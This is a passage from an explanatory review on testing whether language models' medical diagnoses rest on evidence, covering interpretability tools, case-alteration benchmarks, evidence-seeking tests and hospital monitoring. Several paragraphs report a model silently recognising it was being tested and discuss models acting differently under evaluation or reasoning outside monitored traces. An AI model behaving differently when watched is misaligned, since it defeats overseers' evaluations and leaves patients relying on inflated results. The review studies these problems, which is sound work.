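*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported this finding with other methods, which was necessary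 because the descriptions are also generated text, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful wording.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. For a diagnosis, such a tool might show whether the model represented the disease before it wrote the first step of its argument.

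Finding a concept inside a model does not prove that the answer depended on it. In the diabetes study by Liu, Ding and colleagues, models often failed to use risk information that their internal activity contained. A stronger test would be to change the activity that represents a clinical finding and check whether the diagnosis changes. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had done this, or that had compared a model's internal reasoning with its written reasoning, though their search was not exhaustive.

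The need for such checks is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's trace is also less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning outside the trace, even an accurate trace will show less of how they reached an answer.

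In the account published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey also writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its earlier aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, because this has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move towards more practical goals a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For now, inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal that an explanation left something out, but it cannot confirm that a diagnosis came from the reasons given.

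### Doctors reconstruct their reasons too

One reply is that doctors often cannot report how they reached a diagnosis either. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. Clancey thought this was normal for experts, because the steps between a finding and a conclusion are usually the same from one patient to the next, and an expert doesn't need to go through them each time.

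The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject a language model merely because its explanation came after its answer. No doctor can give a perfect account of their own reasoning, so requiring one from a model would be another case of the "superhuman human" fallacy. The hint experiment also does not show that models are worse than doctors in this respect, because Afolabi and colleagues did not give doctors the same hints.

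The comparison means that a doctor's explanation is weaker evidence of how the doctor reached an answer than it seems, but it doesn't make a model's explanation any stronger. Patients and colleagues also have other reasons to trust a doctor, such as years of supervised practice and the chance to ask the doctor about a particular patient. A model's record on one set of cases may be a less reliable guide to its performance on another, since adding a single line could reduce the accuracy of three leading models from about 90% to below 30%.

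An explanation constructed after the answer can still be useful. Clancey notes that doctors use causal arguments to check a diagnosis they have already made, for example by asking how bacteria that normally live in the mouth could have reached the heart. If there is no plausible route, they may need to reconsider. A doctor can use a model's explanation in the same way, by checking that the findings it cites are in the patient's chart and support the diagnosis. This tests the argument whether or not it produced the answer, but it cannot reveal influences the explanation omits.

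## Which tests show that an answer rests on the evidence?

A written explanation can omit whatever produced the answer, so researchers also test answers by changing the case. They alter one fact, work out how the answer should change, and check whether it changes that way. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models usually responded to strong new evidence. But they also changed answers for irrelevant reasons, kept diagnoses that the altered facts no longer supported, and stopped asking questions too early.

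### One case, five changes

Suppose a woman has diarrhea and tiredness, and 20% of such patients at her clinic have celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Her blood test is positive. A positive result is 20 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, and a negative result is one tenth as common. The positive test raises her odds of having the disease from 1:4 to 20:4, or a probability of about 83%.

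| Change to the case | What a grounded answer should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the test result | Fall to 20%, with the test as the obvious next step |
| Add that she wears contact lenses | Stay at 83% |
| Make the test result negative | Fall to about 2% |
| Move her to a practice where 1% of such patients have the disease | Fall to about 17% |
| Reveal the test result only on request | Ask for it before settling on a diagnosis |

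In the fourth change, the same positive test raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99. A paragraph about how well her symptoms and blood test fit celiac disease would read equally well in both places, but at the practice most patients with a positive result would not have the disease.

Researchers need to edit both irrelevant details, such as the contact lenses, and relevant ones, such as the negative test, because a program that never changes its answer would pass the first check and one that changes its answer after any edit would seem to pass the second. A language model's answers also vary between runs, so researchers need to run the unaltered case several times to measure that variation.

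### Changes that should not matter

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", without changing the patient descriptions. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of the questions. On those 68, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B.

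The drop shows that the original scores depended partly on the models seeing the right answer among the options, and real patients do not come with a list of options. But a model that reasoned through the case could still do worse on the version without the right answer, although the researchers argue that it would do equally well on both. A test-taker only has to pick the best option when the right one is present, but has to be sure that every other option is wrong when it is missing. That is harder for people too, though the study did not test any.

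Irrelevant facts can also change answers. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (a 2025 paper from NYU Langone and other centers) added sentences that used a medical word in a non-medical sense or mentioned an unrelated health condition. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used distracting sentences that each pointed to a particular wrong option. The models' internal activity marked the distracting sentence as the one that fitted the case least, even when the model chose the option it pointed to. Blocking the suspect sentence inside the model raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points on these questions and lowered it by about two points on questions without a distraction. The three models therefore contained the information needed to ignore the sentence but did not use it.

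Even a change of wording can increase a model's errors. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave 12 open models the same facts in two forms, a clinical description and a patient's own voice. The error rate rose from 36.5% with the clinical descriptions to 46.2% with the patients' voices. All the models were fairly small. Larger ones may cope better, but size made no clear difference to the increase among these 12.

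### Changes that should reverse the diagnosis

In *MedEinst*, Wenting Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. A language model wrote the second case in each pair by replacing the findings that favored the original disease with findings that favored a closely competing diagnosis, and keeping the rest. GPT-5 diagnosed the original case correctly in 54% of pairs, but both cases correctly in only 16%. In 28% of pairs, it diagnosed the original case correctly but gave the altered case the same diagnosis.

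*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) uses 217 pairs of case descriptions about pregnancy and childhood illness. A medical team wrote them as a patient or parent would describe the problem. In one, a parent describes a ten-day-old baby who refuses to eat. Within each pair, the team changed as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct.

A model can get one or both cases wrong even if it isn't just repeating its first diagnosis, because two right answers are harder to get than one. If a model is equally accurate on both cases and its errors are unrelated, the share of pairs with both right is the square of its accuracy. The last column of the table gives that share.

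| Test | Model | Original right | Both right | Both right if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedEinst* | GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 29% |
| *MedEinst* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 29% |
| *MedEinst* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| *MamaBench* | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 58% | 60% |
| *MamaBench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 61% | 67% |

GPT-5.4's drop from 77% to 58% is about what we would expect from requiring two right answers. Adewuyi and colleagues' main measure counts any wrong answer to the altered case, whether or not the model repeated its first diagnosis, yet they present such drops as evidence that models miss the decisive detail. The *MedEinst* results are much stronger evidence that models stick to their first diagnosis, because the shares are well below those in the last column and the researchers counted repeated diagnoses directly.

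The *MedEinst* cases have their own weakness. The researchers kept only originals in which the two diseases had been almost equally probable, so the "right" answer to the original was often a close call. The altered case should have been clearer. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found 96% valid, but agreeing that a diagnosis suits a case is easier than finding it. This was also true for the models. At least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to agree that each altered case pointed to the new disease, but when GPT-5 had to name the disease itself, it succeeded in only 29% of the pairs whose original it had diagnosed correctly.

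Searching medical texts may not help. In *MamaBench*, the two descriptions in each pair were so similar that an ordinary search returned nearly the same passages for both. With a method that ran a separate search for each detail the first search had neglected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both answers right in 65% of pairs, up from 61%.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 questions that combine a familiar clue with a fact that cancels it. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but has no brain because of a birth defect. Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. In a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with amputated limbs, o1 invented a forehead cuff. These models are now old, and the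 doctors also missed a third of the questions.

Researchers can also ask the model to change the case itself. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models had to alter a case slightly so that a specified different answer became correct. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. In more than half of the failures, the change was medically plausible but too weak to change which answer was correct. A model can therefore answer a question correctly without being able to identify what would make that answer wrong.

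### How far a judgement should move

Most new facts should make a diagnosis somewhat more or less likely without reversing it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. The main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then made the breathing measurements worse or better by three degrees.

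Worse measurements raised the estimate by an average of 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, and better ones lowered it by 12, 19 and 26. Neutral information didn't change the estimate, and repeated information barely did. This is a good result by the standards of the five-change example, although the model responded more to worse measurements than to better ones. The model used the measurements, but its estimates were barely better than guessing at predicting which of the unaltered patients would need a ventilator, with an AUC of 0.545.

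The researchers also gave the model an invented figure for its own previous estimate, which they varied from 10% to 90% while keeping the current measurements the same. Its new estimate rose by 26 points across that range. The invented figure contained no information about the patient, but the model had no way to detect this, and a real earlier estimate might have reflected useful data that was no longer available. The result shows that a mistaken assessment can carry over into the next one, but it is not a test of base rates.

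*Represented but misread* (2026) provides a cleaner test of base rates, from outside medicine. Models judged whether texts were written by people or by AI, after reading that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text is by AI from 1:4 to 4:1, so it should multiply a model's odds by 16. Gemma 3 12B multiplied them by about 1.6 and Qwen3 8B by about 4. Developers had not yet trained these versions to follow instructions, so the models people use may do better.

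Medical schools test this skill with the script concordance test. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as a way to assess judgement in ambiguous situations. A question might describe a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung and then add that one leg is swollen. The test-taker rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and a panel of experts answers the same question. In the usual scoring, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and other answers earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 1/2 and 1/6 of a point.

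PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 such questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, lists the comparison groups as 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents. They chose the extreme answers too often and did not recognize when a new fact should leave their judgment unchanged.

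Like MYCIN's evaluations, a script concordance test measures agreement with experts. A model that answers +2 when most experts say +1 has moved in the right direction, and the experts could be too cautious. Jiang and colleagues call the test a "deliberately constrained proxy" for clinical reasoning. *ER-Reason* (2025) brings the test closer to practice by taking questions from real emergency notes and adding the evidence in stages, so each answer has to build on the one before.

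### Asking for missing evidence

*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 468 cases in two ways. In one, the models read the whole case. In the other, they started with little more than the patient's main complaint and had to ask for the history, examination and test results. Accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower on average when the models had to ask. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 65% to 49%.

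Some drop is unavoidable, because anyone who must find the evidence will miss part of it. A more telling result is that Gemini gave complete supporting evidence, from the information it had requested, in only 43% of cases. So it must have named the right disease without full support in at least 7% of cases, which an ordinary accuracy score would count as successes.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds from a first visit to long-term treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. On average, the models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and only 26% in the last, often missing genetic results that affect the choice of treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to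 score higher (correlation 0.69). This does not prove that asking for more would have helped the weaker models, since better models may be better at both asking and interpreting.

About half of the diagnoses that were fully right in the first round were no longer fully right in the third. Usually the model still gave the right broad disease, such as acute myeloid leukemia, but not the exact subtype that the third round required, so stricter marking explains part of the drop.

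In the same study, graders using a version of the IDEA rubric rated 91% of the models' reasoning traces as high quality, although the models often failed to request important tests. The study's abstract says that these ratings "decorrelated from accuracy", but its results give a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models. Models with higher-rated reasoning tended to be more accurate, but the ratings could not show whether a particular answer rested on enough evidence.

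### A baseline that only counts words

A high exam score means more if a very simple program can't match it. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built such a program for 719 exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis from five options. GPT-4o first picked out five clinical facts from each question. The program then searched a huge collection of text and counted how often each disease appeared, and how often it appeared near each fact. Write C(d) for the first count and C(d, x) for the second. The score for a disease is

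C(d) × [C(d, x₁) ÷ C(d)] × … × [C(d, x₅) ÷ C(d)]

This is Bayes' theorem for independent findings, with word counts in place of medical frequencies. One question described a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that got worse after exercise. These facts appeared near "myasthenia gravis", the right answer, more often than near the other options.

The program was right 46.7% of the time, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text. When the program used a reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, it scored 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA 65B. Guessing would give 20%. The two models' exam scores are therefore no evidence that they weighed the patients' findings in any sophisticated way.

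However, the match does not prove that the models were counting words. The program and OLMo were right on the same 25% of questions, only slightly more than the 21% expected if their successes were unrelated. Counting is also unlikely to explain the scores of newer models. GPT-5 and three others scored 96% to 97% on the Japanese licensing exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. The exams differ, but the gap in scores is very large.

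Altering a case would quickly reveal the word counter's weaknesses. It ignores findings the patient does not have, so changing "drooping eyelid" to "no drooping eyelid" would remove a clue without counting against the disease. It also has no real base rates, because C(d) measures how often people write about a disease, and they write a lot about some rare ones.

### What a pass or a failure proves

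If an answer changes correctly when one fact changes, the answer depended on that fact in that case. The answer may still be wrong, as Qwen3-8B's ventilator estimates often were, and it may ignore other facts that the test didn't change. Confidence requires testing many kinds of changes across many kinds of patients, including patients unlike those in the original test.

Failing a test can be more decisive than passing it. A model that keeps diagnosing appendicitis in a patient who has no appendix is not using the whole case. But the researchers must be right about how the answer should have changed. A diagnosis supported by three independent findings should still hold when one is removed, and a case that has been edited into contradiction may have no correct answer.

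A model may also recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to before its release. An altered exam question is easy to recognize because it contains one odd detail and a list of options. A model that treats the question as a possible trick may search for the odd detail more carefully than it would in a patient's long, untidy record, which would inflate its score. It could also mistake a genuine but unusual finding for a trap, which would lower its score.

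Researchers can reduce this problem by altering realistic records and mixing them with unaltered ones. They can also compare a model's answers with and without signs that the case is a test. Keeping the altered cases private prevents developers from training a model on them. But a model that behaves differently in tests could pass all of these checks if it could still detect that the records were artificial, so researchers also need to observe it in ordinary use.

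### Fields with an outside check

In mathematics, people can trust a proof that software such as Lean has checked, whether it came from a careful mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, because the software tests every step against fixed rules. They only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Forecasters can check weather forecasts almost as well, though more slowly. They can compare every forecast with the actual weather, usually within days, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

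A diagnosis has no check that is both immediate and complete. Doctors have to wait for a biopsy, follow-up or an autopsy, and each can leave the question open:

- *Biopsy.* The needle may miss the diseased tissue, and doctors take samples mainly from patients they already suspect. Suppose a program detects 60 of 100 cancers and only the patients it flags have a biopsy. All 60 cancers are confirmed and nobody looks for the other 40, so its sensitivity seems to be 100% when it is really 60%.
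- *Follow-up.* Many illnesses go away before anyone identifies them, as some of the Leeds patients' abdominal pain did. Treatment also changes the course of a disease, and a patient who recovers on an antibiotic may have had a virus.
- *Autopsy.* This often gives the firmest answer, but only for patients who die, and only for the few whose bodies doctors examine. It can also reveal a disease that had nothing to do with the symptoms.

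Some parts of a diagnosis are easier to check. A doctor can check the chart for the findings a model cites, and software can redo a probability calculation. A laboratory may identify an organism within days, which let Yu and colleagues check MYCIN's prescriptions. But a correct calculation from accurately copied findings can still lead to the wrong disease if the model never requested the finding that mattered. Because outside checks in medicine are slow and partial, how a model reaches its answers matters more than it does for a proof.

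### New patients and monitoring

Prospective testing means recording a model's answers for new patients before anyone knows the outcome. This rules out memorized answers and hindsight. If researchers include every eligible patient, they also get the real base rate. They should commit to one version of the model beforehand, and the people who decide the final diagnosis should not see the model's answer.

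The Leeds team did most of this in 1971. A silent trial like theirs, in which doctors never see the output, is a safe way to measure accuracy. To measure the benefit to patients, researchers have to give the model to only some doctors or patients, preferably chosen at random.

Even a good trial can miss rare errors. Suppose a model overlooks a dangerous disease in one of every 1,000 patients. The chance that a trial of 300 patients contains no such error is

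0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

With 3,000 patients, the chance is still about 5%. Hospitals can reach such numbers by continuing to check the model after release.

Monitoring also catches changes that no earlier trial could have covered. A hospital may start to receive different patients or record findings differently, and a developer may replace the model. The Epic sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than in its maker's tests, and hospitals could discover this only by measuring its performance on their own patients. A hospital can track a model's predictive value and calibration, and rerun a private set of altered cases whenever the model changes.

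These checks need to include some patients the model did not flag. Otherwise, as in the biopsy example, monitoring will count only the errors that someone already had a reason to look for. A hospital could follow up a random sample of these patients after a few months, though for a rare disease even a large sample may contain no missed cases.
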